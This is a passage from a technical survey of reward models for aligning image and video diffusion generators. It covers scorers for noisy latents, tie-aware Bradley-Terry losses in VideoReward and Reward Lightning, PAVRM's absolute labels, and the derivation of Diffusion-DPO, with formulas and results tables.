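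Training with the registers avoided the large drops in quality, although CLIP-IQA fell slightly on FLUX.1-dev. The normalised correction probably helps, because it limits how far each target can lie from the frozen generator's step. Leaving the last, low-noise steps uncorrected may help too, because a generator could add fine patterns during those steps that inflate the score.

Training with the registers needed 14 to 33 times fewer GPU-hours than Flow-GRPO to reach the same HPSv3 score. A large saving is plausible because a target for every step carries far more information than one reward per finished image. The exact factor is less certain because Feng and colleagues don't say whether the hours include training the registers or labelling their data. An equal HPSv3 score also doesn't mean equally good images. On FLUX.1-dev, Flow-GRPO's final generator was better on both quality measures.

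HPSv3 is both the teacher and the evaluator in this comparison, and there are no human ratings of the trained generators. The results show that the registers pass on HPSv3's preferences efficiently. Whether people would prefer the images depends on how well HPSv3 predicts human preferences once a generator has been optimised for it.

Steering raised the time per image from 3.0 to 5.4 seconds, or to 4.0 seconds when it corrected only the steps above $t = 0.8$. Peak memory rose from 16.9 to 17.6 GiB, while the alternatives with separate scorers used 27 to 34 GiB. Steering was less successful with ImageReward as the target. It reached 1.47 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, while Demon, a search method that calls ImageReward directly, reached 1.60.

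### Comparing trajectories at several steps

Xian and colleagues designed Trajectory Advantages Preference Optimization (TAPO) for trajectories whose ranking changes from step to step. It adds randomness to the sampler and compares scores from several steps before choosing a winner. Their scorer, the Score-based Latent Reward Model (SLRM), has learnable task tokens similar to the registers, but it uses the whole diffusion model, while the registers use only its early blocks. They report better evaluation of noisy latents and better-aligned generators for images and video.

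Agreement across steps is useful evidence, but weaker than the same number of independent judgements, because one scorer supplies all the rankings and later states inherit much of their content from earlier ones. A bias towards bright colours, for example, would probably appear at every step and pass the check. Some conflicts between steps also help locate mistakes, which a step-wise method needs to do. If a trajectory is ahead at $t = 0.8$ because of its layout but behind at $t = 0.3$ because its hands have come out badly, the mistake probably happened between those two levels.

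### Estimating a value instead of a rank

Go, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, also learn from existing reward models, but they try to keep the size of the reward. In principle, their model $V$ minimises the squared difference between its output for a noisy latent and the teacher's score $r$ for the clean image:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(V(x_t) - r(x_0)\big)^2\right]$$

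The best prediction is the average reward of the clean images that the latent could become. For the latent that could become an image scoring 3 or −1, the average is 1, whereas the teacher's rankings gave a gap of 0. The output is on the teacher's scale, so it can replace the final reward when a training run stops early.

A sampler meant to favour each image in proportion to $e^r$ needs the logarithm of the average of $e^r$, about 2.3 in this example, rather than the plain average of the rewards. Go and colleagues chose the plain average because it trained more stably, and they show that the two nearly agree when the possible rewards are close together.

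The model uses a small layer to connect the early blocks of a frozen generator, which can process noisy latents, to the later part of an existing reward model, which makes up most of that model. To choose where to cut the two networks, the procedure uses 200 images. For each pair of cutting points, it fits the linear map that best predicts the reward model's features for the clean image from the generator's features for a noisy latent. It picks the pair with the smallest error, then fine-tunes the connecting layer and the reward model's part on unlabelled images. The reward model has to be cut early. In a test with CLIP, later cuts reduced the share of correct image-text matches from around 49% to below 5%, and fine-tuning couldn't restore it.

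In practice, the fine-tuning mostly matches features rather than scores. For HPSv3, it trains the visual features that go into the language model and never runs the language model itself. This saves a lot of computation but weakens the claim that the output is an average reward. Scoring averaged features causes the same problem as scoring a blurred predicted image, except that the averaging happens in the features instead of the image.

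Go and colleagues measured accuracy, in percent, as noise increased. The stitched models use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and DiNa-LRM is the released version:

| Test set | Scorer | $t = 0.25$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | DiNa-LRM | 81.4 | 80.7 | 78.2 | 65.2 |
| | Stitched HPSv2 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 78.9 | 74.7 |
| | Stitched HPSv3 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 80.9 | 75.7 |
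| ImageReward | DiNa-LRM | 60.8 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 54.1 |
| | Stitched HPSv2 | 67.0 | 65.3 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
| | Stitched HPSv3 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 64.2 | 59.7 |

Up to $t = 0.5$, the stitched HPSv3 is within about a point of the original on clean images. DiNa-LRM does drop sharply in the table, and on HPDv2 almost all of the drop comes after $t = 0.75$. The better results at $t = 0.9$ show that the latents still contain usable evidence there.

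Stitching HPSv2 took about 10 GPU-hours for 512-pixel images. When used to guide sampling, the stitched model replaced a gradient through the reward model, the decoder and the generator. The time per image fell from 53 to 17 seconds and peak memory from 56 to 26 GB, while the ImageReward score rose from 0.96 to 1.22.

During training, the generator can stop at a noisy latent, and the stitched model computes the reward from it. This cut training time for DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method, from 192 to 85 GPU-hours with almost the same final scores. DRaFT, which backpropagates the reward through the last denoising step, went from 128 to 95 GPU-hours, and its GenEval score rose from 0.53 to 0.69. These figures appear to exclude the time spent on stitching. The runs used two rewards, so at roughly 10 hours each, stitching would take up more than half of DRaFT's saving the first time,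 though a stitched model can be reused.

Stopping DiffusionNFT between steps 12 and 17 of 25 worked best, while stopping between steps 2 and 12 gave consistently worse generators. Go and colleagues conclude that values from very noisy latents are less useful for fine-tuning. But their version of DiffusionNFT trains only on noise levels above the stopping point, so stopping early also means less training on the later part of generation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

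## Video scorers: ties, absolute labels and the size of the gap

A ranking by HPSv3 shows which image scored higher but not by how much. Human comparisons lose the same information when an annotator has to pick a winner between two samples that look equally good. Such pairs are common in video. In the main benchmark for video scorers, annotators called more than half of the motion comparisons ties.

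Among video scorers, VideoReward adds ties to the Bradley-Terry model, Reward Lightning applies this tie model to noisy latents, and PAVRM replaces pairs with labels of "good" or "bad".

### VideoReward: three losses, one set of annotators

To build VideoReward, Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, 2025) collected 108,000 videos that 12 text-to-video models generated from 16,000 prompts. Annotators compared 182,000 pairs of videos from the same prompt on visual quality, motion quality and match to the text, and could call a tie on each. They also scored every video from 1 to 5, so the pairwise and absolute labels can be compared directly.

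The backbone is Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model that sees two frames per second of video. The team trained it in three ways. Regression predicts the 1-to-5 scores, plain Bradley-Terry learns from the winners and losers, and the third version also models ties. These are accuracies in percent on VideoGen-RewardBench, a separate set of 26,500 pairs:

| Training | Overall, without ties | Motion, without ties | Motion, with ties | Visual quality, with ties |
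|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50.3 | 49.6 | 59.1 | 47.4 |
| Regression | 70.2 | 65.6 | 61.2 | 54.2 |
| Bradley-Terry | 72.6 | 73.5 | 59.4 | 52.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with ties | 73.4 | 72.4 | 64.6 | 60.5 |

When the test includes ties, a scorer predicts a tie if the gap between its scores for the two videos is below a cut-off, which is set for each scorer to give the highest accuracy. Random scores reach 59.1% on motion because a high enough cut-off turns every prediction into a tie.

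Plain Bradley-Terry is eight points better than regression at picking the video with better motion. When ties count, though, it does hardly better than random scores, because the size of the gap between its two scores barely indicates whether people saw a difference. Regression does slightly better on this measure, perhaps because it also trains on the videos in tied pairs, which often have equal scores.

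The tie model is clearly the best of the three at recognising ties in motion and visual quality, but on overall quality it raises accuracy with ties only from 61.2% to 61.5%.

### A threshold for ties

The tie model dates from 1967 and is the work of the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper. Suppose an annotator perceives the true gap $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ plus some logistic noise, and names a winner only if the perceived gap exceeds $\log\theta$ in either direction. Then

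$$P(A) = \sigma(\Delta - \log\theta), \qquad P(B) = \sigma(-\Delta - \log\theta)$$

and a tie has the remaining probability:

$$P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,e^{-\Delta}}{(1 + \theta e^{-\Delta})(\theta + e^{-\Delta})}$$

With $\theta = 1$, the threshold is zero, ties disappear and the formula is plain Bradley-Terry. VideoReward sets $\theta = 5$, so the perceived gap has to exceed 1.61 for either video to win. At a true gap of 0, A and B each win with probability $1/(1+5)$, or one sixth.

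| Reward gap | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

The loss is the negative log of the probability assigned to the annotator's choice. When that choice is a tie, the gradient on each score has size $|P(A) - P(B)|$ and pulls the two scores together. It is 0 when the scores are equal and 0.57 when they differ by 2. PickScore's target of 0.5 for each image in a tie has a similar effect.

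A decided pair instead pushes its scores apart with force $1 - P(A)$. At a gap of 2, this force is 0.40, against 0.12 under the plain loss. The tie model therefore widens the gaps between clear winners and losers more than plain Bradley-Terry, and depends on the tied pairs to keep the scores of similar videos close.

### Where the plain loss puts tied pairs

Plain Bradley-Terry has no outcome for a tie, so a developer has to drop tied votes or make annotators choose. These options distort the gap in opposite directions. Suppose people follow the tie model with $\theta = 5$ and a pair has a true gap of 0.5. Then A wins 25% of the votes, B wins 11%, and 64% are ties.

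If the developer drops the ties, A has 70% of the remaining votes, and the plain loss is lowest at a gap of 0.83. If annotators have to choose and pick at random when they see no difference, A gets 57% of the votes, and the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.28.

| True gap | Plain loss, ties dropped | Plain loss, ties forced into random choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 3.12 | 1.30 |

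In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove the shrinkage in the last column for text reward models. They had no human-labelled data with ties and got the ties from language models, so VideoReward is the more realistic test.

Generalisation makes the problem worse. If the developer drops ties, the plain loss never includes pairs that everyone calls a tie, so nothing keeps the two scores in such a pair close. For example, if the video with the steadier camera wins almost every decided pair, the scorer may learn to raise its score sharply as steadiness increases. It will then give a large gap to two videos whose difference in steadiness nobody cared about. On VideoReward's validation set, the scorer trained with the plain loss gave many tied pairs sizeable gaps, whereas the tie model kept most of them near zero.

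These false gaps do little harm when the scorer only has to pick the better of two videos, since either choice is fine. They matter when a training method uses their size. Reward-weighted regression, one of the methods Liu and colleagues tested, trains a generator on existing videos, weighting each by $e^r$. A false gap of 1.5 makes one of two equally good videos count 4.5 times as much as the other. GRPO divides a group's scores by their standard deviation, which removes their overall scale but doesn't shrink false gaps relative to real ones.

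In *GenRM-Flow*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator on raw rewards from another copy of the generator, and training collapsed within about 250 steps. They blame large differences in reward scale between prompts and noise levels. Normalising the rewards within each group prevented the collapse.

### Steering with a reward on noisy latents

VideoReward itself scores decoded frames. To steer a video while the generator is making it, Liu and colleagues trained a second scorer from a few early layers of a video generator. It learns from inherited labels, with the same noise added to both videos in a pair. At each sampling step, the scorer's gradient changes the predicted velocity:

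$$\tilde{v} = v - w\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla r(x_t, t)$$

The sampler moves against the velocity, so the extra term moves the latent towards a higher reward. The factor $t/(1-t)$ grows with the noise, so the scorer has the most influence when noise obscures the video most. The correction also depends on the scale of the scores, so the chosen strength of $w = 100$ suits only this scorer. Yet the latent scorer is trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, without the tie model.

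Steering towards better motion worked only when the scorer had been trained on noisy latents. VideoReward then scored the steered video higher than the unsteered one 74.6% of the time. With a scorer trained only on clean latents, this fell to 38.6%, so steering made the videos worse. Scoring the predicted clean video instead produced unusable results.

Users can choose how to weight the three qualities, but favoring two can hurt the third. With all the weight on visual quality and motion, the steered videos won 86% of comparisons on visual quality and 93% on motion, but only 27% on how well they matched the text. VideoReward also judged these comparisons, and its developers warn that its scores can stay high while people see a marked drop in quality.

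### PAVRM: good or bad, without a pair

The Process-Aware Video Reward Model (PAVRM), from *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, is trained without preference pairs, perhaps partly because videos take so long to generate. Each training video took about half an hour on a GPU with Wan2.1, an open video generator with 14 billion parameters. This limited the developers to one video per prompt, which left no same-prompt pairs to compare.

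Annotators rated each video as qualified, partially qualified or unqualified for physical plausibility and for subject deformation. The team labeled a video good if it was qualified on both and bad if it was unqualified on both, then discarded the rest, which left about 24,000 videos.

The scorer consists of the generator's first eight blocks, a learned query that gathers features from all frames, and a small network that outputs a score. Each training step adds noise at a random level and applies the ordinary loss for yes-or-no labels, with $y = 1$ for a good video:

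$$L = -\,y\log\sigma(r) - (1-y)\log\big(1 - \sigma(r)\big)$$

Here a single score corresponds to a probability that the video is good, 50% for a score of 0 and 88% for a score of 2. These probabilities apply only to a population without middling videos, so they are probably too extreme for everyday use.

This loss is closer to Bradley-Terry than it looks. Suppose two videos receive independent labels and exactly one of them turns out to be good. The chance that it is A is

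$$\frac{\sigma(r_A)\,\big(1-\sigma(r_B)\big)}{\sigma(r_A)\,\big(1-\sigma(r_B)\big) + \sigma(r_B)\,\big(1-\sigma(r_A)\big)} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Absolute labels therefore imply a gap for every pair of videos, and they also fix the constant that pairs leave free.

The team first froze the generator and trained only a small network on its features, at a noise level of 0.2. This probe classified videos as good or bad with 78.8% accuracy, whichever layer the features came from. VideoReward's motion score was equally accurate on decoded videos, but only with a cut-off chosen on the test set. Training the generator's blocks as well, at random noise levels, raised accuracy to 85.5% at high noise. The final version averaged 84.2% over all noise levels. The test set has only 400 videos, so the standard error is almost two percentage points.

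Another weakness of these accuracies is that the scorer sees the prompt, so it could get many labels right by learning which scenes usually fail. A gymnast, for example, is more likely to come out deformed than a person sitting at a desk. That knowledge doesn't help in training, where the scorer has to tell good from bad videos of the same scene. With one video per prompt, the test can't separate the two abilities. Same-prompt pairs avoid the problem because the prompt's difficulty affects both videos equally.

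### Training a generator with PAVRM

The training method, Process Reward Feedback Learning (PRFL), alternates between two updates. The first is ordinary training on a real video, which keeps the generator from drifting. In the second, the generator denoises pure noise to a randomly chosen level, and gradients pass only through the last denoising step. PAVRM scores the resulting noisy latent without decoding it, and the update raises that score. Because the level varies, the reward trains every stage of generation over many updates.

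The size of PAVRM's scores matters here because the loss is minus the score times a constant. The zero point doesn't affect the update, but it would be useful for rejecting bad videos or reporting what share of a generator's output is acceptable.

The team tested PRFL on Wan2.1 at 480p against three other ways of training it. Dynamic degree is the share of videos that are not static, and human anatomy is the share of frames without visible deformities:

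| Training | Dynamic degree, own prompts | Anatomy, own prompts | Dynamic degree, VBench | Anatomy, VBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 74.4 |
| Real videos only | 44.0 | 92.8 | 62.5 | 84.8 |
| Reward-weighted regression with VideoReward | 60.0 | 91.9 | 65.3 | 79.7 |
| Reward Feedback Learning with PickScore, first frame only | 38.0 | 91.7 | 62.5 | 84.9 |
| PRFL | 68.0 | 94.7 | 76.4 | 89.8 |

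PRFL scores highest in every column, but it includes training on real videos, which accounts for much of the improvement. On the team's own prompts, training on real videos alone produced 8.6 of the 10.5 points gained on anatomy and about half of the gain in movement. The reward's contribution is clearest on VBench, a public benchmark, where PRFL increased movement even though training on real videos alone reduced it. Dynamic degree, the movement score, doesn't measure whether the movement looks right. The human comparison is better evidence of that, since 30 people judged videos from 25 prompts and preferred PRFL to each of the three alternatives.

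Rewards from the middle third of the generation steps were more useful than those from either other third, but using all the steps worked best. The untuned generator averaged 81.0 across all the team's metrics. Training on only the noisiest third of the steps raised this to 82.3, the middle third to 87.0, the last third to 85.0, and the full range to 89.6.

The saving in computation is large for video. Reward Feedback Learning on decoded frames ran out of memory with all 81 frames, so the comparison run decoded only the first. That run took 72 seconds per training step and used 55 GB of memory. PRFL handled all 81 frames in 51 seconds per step, using 67 GB.

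### Reward Lightning: ties on video latents

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) return to pairwise preferences in *Reward Lightning*. They wanted a scorer that could guide a video generator as it learned to generate in only one to four steps. The scorer starts from Wan2.2, the successor to Wan2.1, and takes noisy latents as input. It gathers features with a query that depends on the noise level, so it can attend to layout at high noise and texture at low noise.

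The scorer learns from 64,390 pairs, but people compared few of the videos directly. For the 30,000 pairs from the target generator, five annotators rated each video from 1 to 3 on text match, motion and visual quality. The video with the higher weighted total wins, with visual quality counting half as much as the other two, and a difference of 1 or less is a tie. Another 17,000 pairs are labeled by rule. Real videos rank above generated ones, and videos made in many steps rank above those made in few. The remaining pairs come from an existing data set.

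The loss is the tie model with $\theta = 5$. The pairs decided by rule cause trouble, because a scorer can tell real from generated videos by superficial traces and keep widening those gaps. The tie model's strong push on decided pairs probably adds to this. Cheng and colleagues therefore track $\mu$, the average gap on the harder pairs, and cap the gap on the easy ones:

$$L_{\text{easy}} = -\log\sigma\big(\min(\Delta, \mu)\big)$$

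If $\mu$ is 1.2 and a real video already leads a generated one by 3, the pair has no further effect. (The formula in the paper uses the plain sigmoid, so it isn't clear how the cap combines with the tie model.)

The cap mattered far more than the tie model. On VideoGen-RewardBench with ties included, the full scorer reached 72.2%, compared with 61.3% for VideoReward. Without the cap, it fell to 62.2%. Without the pairs of real and generated videos, it reached 65.1%, so those pairs seem to help only when something limits their gaps. Replacing the tie model with plain Bradley-Terry lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The same replacement had a larger effect on GenAI-Bench, which has older and shorter videos, lowering accuracy from 59.9% to 56.4%.

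To train the fast generator, Cheng and colleagues added a second output to the scorer's backbone and trained it to distinguish real videos from generated ones. The generator was trained both to make this output classify its videos as real and to raise the reward. Because both signals came from the same features, their gradients mostly agreed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.41. With a separate pixel-space scorer, the average was −0.14, so the two goals worked slightly against each other.

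The four-step generator scored 85.8 on VBench's overall quality measure, compared with 84.2 for the original Wan2.2, which used 80 network evaluations. Human judges saw little difference between them. They preferred the four-step version in 29.6% of comparisons and the original in 26.2%, and called the other 44.2% ties.

### Are pairs really easier to judge?

The usual argument for pairs is that people find comparing easier than rating. Pairs also cancel differences in strictness, because each annotator applies the same standard to both videos. With absolute labels, if one annotator passes 70% of videos and another passes 30% of the same videos, their pass rates differ by about 1.7 in log-odds. Liu and colleagues add that annotators can often prefer one of two videos they scored the same.

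Evidence from Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, points the other way. They had five annotators label videos both singly, as pass or fail, and in pairs. Agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.49 for single videos and 0.35 for pairs. But the comparison is not quite even, because the annotators must have had more than two possible answers for pairs, presumably including ties. The figures for pairs imply chance agreement of about 30%, which is impossible with only two answers. Some of the disagreement may have been about whether a difference was large enough to count.

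The result probably also depends on which videos people see. Pass-or-fail labeling is easy when most videos are either clearly fine or clearly broken, and comparing two videos is hard when both come from the same good generator. As generators improve, fewer videos have obvious faults, which should make pass-or-fail labels less informative.

Lian and colleagues combine the two approaches by pairing any video that passed with any that failed, even from different prompts. This gives many pairs from few labels and puts all prompts on a common scale. Sun and colleagues give a theoretical reason to compare across prompts. Under a Gaussian assumption, the two items in such a pair differ more in true value on average, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. As with PAVRM, the drawback is that the scorer can learn which prompts are difficult.

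Lian and colleagues also treat two passing videos as a tie, with a target of 0.5 for each as in PickScore, to stop the scorer from giving a few good videos extreme scores. They don't do this for two failing videos, because one can be much worse than the other. VideoReward avoids treating such unequal failures as ties by having annotators look at both videos before calling a tie.

### Loss or backbone?

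Reward Lightning beats VideoReward by 11 points, but it has a different backbone, different data and a capped loss, so the total says little about any one of them. Four narrower comparisons are more informative. These are accuracies in percent, without ties:

| Source | Held fixed | Varied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B, same annotators | Regression, Bradley-Terry, with ties | 70.2, 72.6, 73.4 |
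| *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* | Wan2.1, same good-or-bad labels | Yes-or-no loss, Bradley-Terry | 80.1, 79.9 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Wan2.2, same pairs | Bradley-Terry, with ties | 85.9, 86.6 |
| Fu and colleagues | Same 80,000 pairs | Vision-language model, video generator | 78.3, 82.6 |

In the second row, the PAVRM team paired random good videos with random bad ones. The two losses performed equally well on average, though Bradley-Terry was better at high noise and the yes-or-no loss was better at low noise. The average result is consistent with the algebra, since both losses have the same formula for a pair with one good video. The choice of loss made little difference for these labels, but this does not show that people would supply equally good labels in either form.

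The last row suggests that the backbone matters more, but the backbones also differed in size. Fu and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter generator for PAVRM's design and an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model for VideoReward's. With a 1.3-billion-parameter generator, PAVRM's design reached only 76.1% and fell behind.

A cleaner experiment would train both a vision-language model and a video generator of similar size with each loss. VideoReward's data would allow this, because its annotators gave both scores and comparisons for the same videos. The test would need same-prompt pairs, including ties, and the cut-off for a tie would have to be chosen on other data. A control model given only the prompt would measure how much accuracy comes from predicting which scenes are difficult.

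Accuracy alone would still not measure the effect of gap size, so the last step would be to train a generator with each scorer and have people compare the videos. The scores would first have to be on the same scale. Otherwise, a loss that produces larger gaps would have a stronger effect on the generator's training, and the result could be mistaken for an advantage of the labels.

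## Diffusion-DPO: the generator as its own reward model

Many scorers of noisy latents are copies of a generator or get their features from one. Diffusion-DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the generator itself instead of training a separate scorer. The score of a sample depends on how far the generator has moved from its reference model. Wallace and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, adapting it from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a technique for language models published earlier that year.

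### From a reward to a ratio of probabilities

Suppose a reward $r(x_0)$ for finished images exists. A developer wants a generator that earns high rewards but stays close to the reference model, and the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away:

$$\max_{p_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\left[r(x_0)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the prompt is left out to keep the formulas short. This problem has an exact solution:

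$$p^*(x_0)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference model makes two images equally often and one has a reward 1 higher, the best generator makes that image 2.7 times as often as the other when $\beta=1$ and 7.4 times as often when $\beta=0.5$.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x_0)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_0)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)}+\beta\log Z$$

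So any generator that solves this problem reveals the reward it was solving for, up to a constant. $Z$ depends only on the prompt, which makes it the same arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry loss always leaves free, and it drops out of a reward gap. DPO puts the generator in training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$ and fits the ratio to human choices:

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0^w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0^w)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0^l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0^l)}\right)\right]$$

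This is the Bradley-Terry loss with an implicit reward. Minimising it fits a reward model and trains the generator at the same time.

### From images to trajectories

A language model can compute the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words. A diffusion model can't compute the probability of an image this way, because that probability is a sum over all the noisy trajectories that could end in the image. Diffusion-DPO therefore assumes a reward $R$ for a whole trajectory $x_{0:T}$, from the starting noise $x_T$ to the image $x_0$. The reward of an image is the average of $R$ over the trajectories the generator could have taken to reach it.

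The penalty now applies to trajectories too. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, point out that the divergence between trajectories is never smaller than the divergence between images, so the new objective is a lower bound on the old one. The new objective therefore penalizes a generator for changing its trajectories even if it still makes exactly the same images.

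The same algebra as before turns $R$ into a log-ratio of trajectory probabilities. A trajectory's probability is a product over steps, so the log-ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}$$

The loss compares this sum for the winner and the loser, each averaged over the trajectories that could have produced it.

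The derivation doesn't require yes-or-no labels. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues) starts from the same formula but scores both images with a reward model. It uses a squared error to train the generator so that the difference between the two log-ratios equals the difference between the two rewards divided by $\beta$. The generator therefore learns how much better the winner is, which a yes-or-no label doesn't record.

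### Two approximations

The loss cannot be computed in this form because a preference data set stores only finished images, and finding the trajectories that could have led to a given image is intractable. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the image and treats the noised versions as if the generator had produced them on the way to the final image.

As with LRM's training latents, the noised Pick-a-Pic images differ from the states the generator visits, because the images come from other generators and the generator being trained keeps changing. The loss therefore corrects the generator at states it may rarely visit and provides less training signal at the states it does visit.

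The second approximation avoids computing the sum over steps, which would require running the network at every step for every pair. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the loss on an average gap is at most the average of the losses on the separate gaps. Diffusion-DPO minimises this upper bound, which it can estimate from one random noise level at a time.

The bound changes what the generator has to learn. Suppose a pair's gap is +4 at half of the noise levels and −2 at the other half. The average gap is 1, so the exact loss is 0.31 and every level gets the same modest pull of 0.27. The bound is 1.07, with a pull of 0.88 at the levels where the winner is behind and 0.02 at the others. The exact loss allows the winner to have a better layout and worse texture, as long as the total favours it. The bound requires the winner to be ahead at each noise level separately,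 so each level inherits a label that was originally a single judgement on two finished images.

Wu and colleagues avoid the inequality by dropping the sigmoid, which makes the loss on the average gap equal to the average loss. Their method, Diffusion-DRO, compares high-quality example images with samples from the current generator. But the sigmoid also shrinks the gradient on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so without it they have to add a cut-off that stops the margin from growing indefinitely.

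After both approximations, each step is a comparison of Gaussians, and the log-ratios reduce to squared errors in predicting the added noise $\varepsilon$:

$$s=\beta'\left(\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2-\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right)$$

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)\right]$$

The constant $\beta'$ absorbs $\beta$ and the number of steps. Strictly, it should also contain a weight that varies with the noise level, but in practice developers give every level the same weight.

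### What the implicit reward measures

The implicit reward $s$ measures how much better the generator denoises the sample at a given noise level than the reference model does. Each training step needs a labelled pair, one noise level, and a pass through both models for each image. It doesn't need sampling or a decoder. As in LRM, the loss is pairwise and uses noisy latents with inherited labels, but the score comes from a difference in denoising errors rather than a scoring layer.

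Small changes in error produce large rewards. Suppose $\beta'$ is 2,000 and the reference model's error, averaged over the entries of the latent, is 0.2000 on both images. If training lowers the error on the winner to 0.1995 and raises the error on the loser to 0.2005, the implicit rewards are +1 and −1, and the predicted probability that the winner is preferred is 88%. Half of the gap between the rewards comes from the increased error on the loser. Nothing in the loss discourages this increase, and it causes much of the trouble in longer training runs.

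The errors can also be written in terms of predicted clean images. On the straight path between image and noise,

$$\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta\rVert^2=\left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2\lVert x_0-\hat{x}_0\rVert^2$$

so $s$ is positive when the generator's predicted clean image is closer to the real one than the reference model's prediction is. This makes it a different kind of score from LRM's. LRM has to judge a noisy latent without knowing what it will become, and at pure noise it can only give every latent the same score. The implicit reward uses the finished image as part of its target, so even a latent that is almost all noise teaches the generator which images to expect. By the same token, it can't score an unfinished sample unless it also knows the next state or the final image.

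The factor in front affects how credit is assigned across noise levels, falling 81-fold between $t=0.5$ and $t=0.9$. For a flow-matching model, which predicts velocity, the factor is $1/t^2$ and falls only about threefold. Predictions differ more at high noise, which offsets part of the drop, but the two versions of the loss still weight layout and detail quite differently.

To classify new pairs with the implicit reward, a developer would add noise to both images at several levels, average $s$ for each image, and pick the image with the higher average. Each noise draw takes a pass through two generators per image, so ranking images this way would be slower than using one pass through PickScore.

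Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on the Pick-a-Pic comparisons. Removing ties, which made up 12% of the data, left 851,293 pairs. In their human evaluation, people preferred the tuned SDXL to the original, even when the original used a second network to refine the image. That result made the method a standard baseline. SPO and LPO have since beaten it on most automatic measures using a fraction of the training compute.

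### More reward for the early steps

Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, object to treating all steps alike. They argue that people first check whether an image has the right shapes and matches the prompt, and look at details only if it does. The early steps settle the shapes, so they should get more of the credit.

Their method assumes a reward for each generation step and adds up these rewards, multiplying the weight by a discount factor $\gamma$ at each successive step. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 50 steps, the first ten steps get about 65% of the total weight and the last ten get about 1%. With $\gamma=1$, each group of ten gets 20%.

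With step-wise rewards, the constant $Z$ no longer cancels. A reward for a whole trajectory has one constant per prompt, but a reward for a step has one for every noisy state, and two separate trajectories pass through different states. Yang and colleagues show that adding an amount that depends only on the state doesn't change the best generator. If the penalty is strong enough, there is an equivalent reward for which the winner's constants have the larger total, so leaving the constants out gives a lower bound on the likelihood. SPO and LPO don't need this argument because their candidates come from the same noisy state, so the constant cancels exactly.

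The method also stores the trajectories the generator followed, so it doesn't need the forward-noising approximation. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, storing them takes about twice as much memory as storing the finished images. Jensen's bound is harder to avoid. In the main experiment, each update estimates the weighted average inside the sigmoid from a single step, which on average gives the same bound as before.

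For that experiment, the generator made 100,000 trajectories in ten rounds, five per prompt, and HPSv2 ranked the images. These are results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on new prompts:

| Training | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.12 | 5.62 |
| No discount ($\gamma=1$) | 29.04 | 5.94 |
| Discount of 0.9 | 30.09 | 6.31 |

HPSv2 also supplied the labels, so the aesthetic score and the human comparison are better evidence. People preferred the discounted version to the undiscounted one 65.1% of the time. The two versions differ only in the discount factor, so comparing them isolates the effect of the weighting, but it doesn't show how Diffusion-DPO itself would have done. Even a discount of 0.99 made training faster and more stable than no discount. In one example, with the prompt "A green colored rabbit", the discounted version's predicted clean image was recognisable as a rabbit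 by the third to fifth step, when the other models' predictions still looked more like a mouse.

LPO's finding that the noisiest quarter of generation was the most useful also supports this. However, a fixed discount reduces the credit given to late steps even in pairs where texture decided the vote.

### A target for each step

In Diffusion-DPO, the generator's target at each step is the noise that was added to one particular image. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (DDSPO) replaces it with the prediction of another model. On the winner's side, the target comes from a model that denoises well, and on the loser's side from one that denoises badly:

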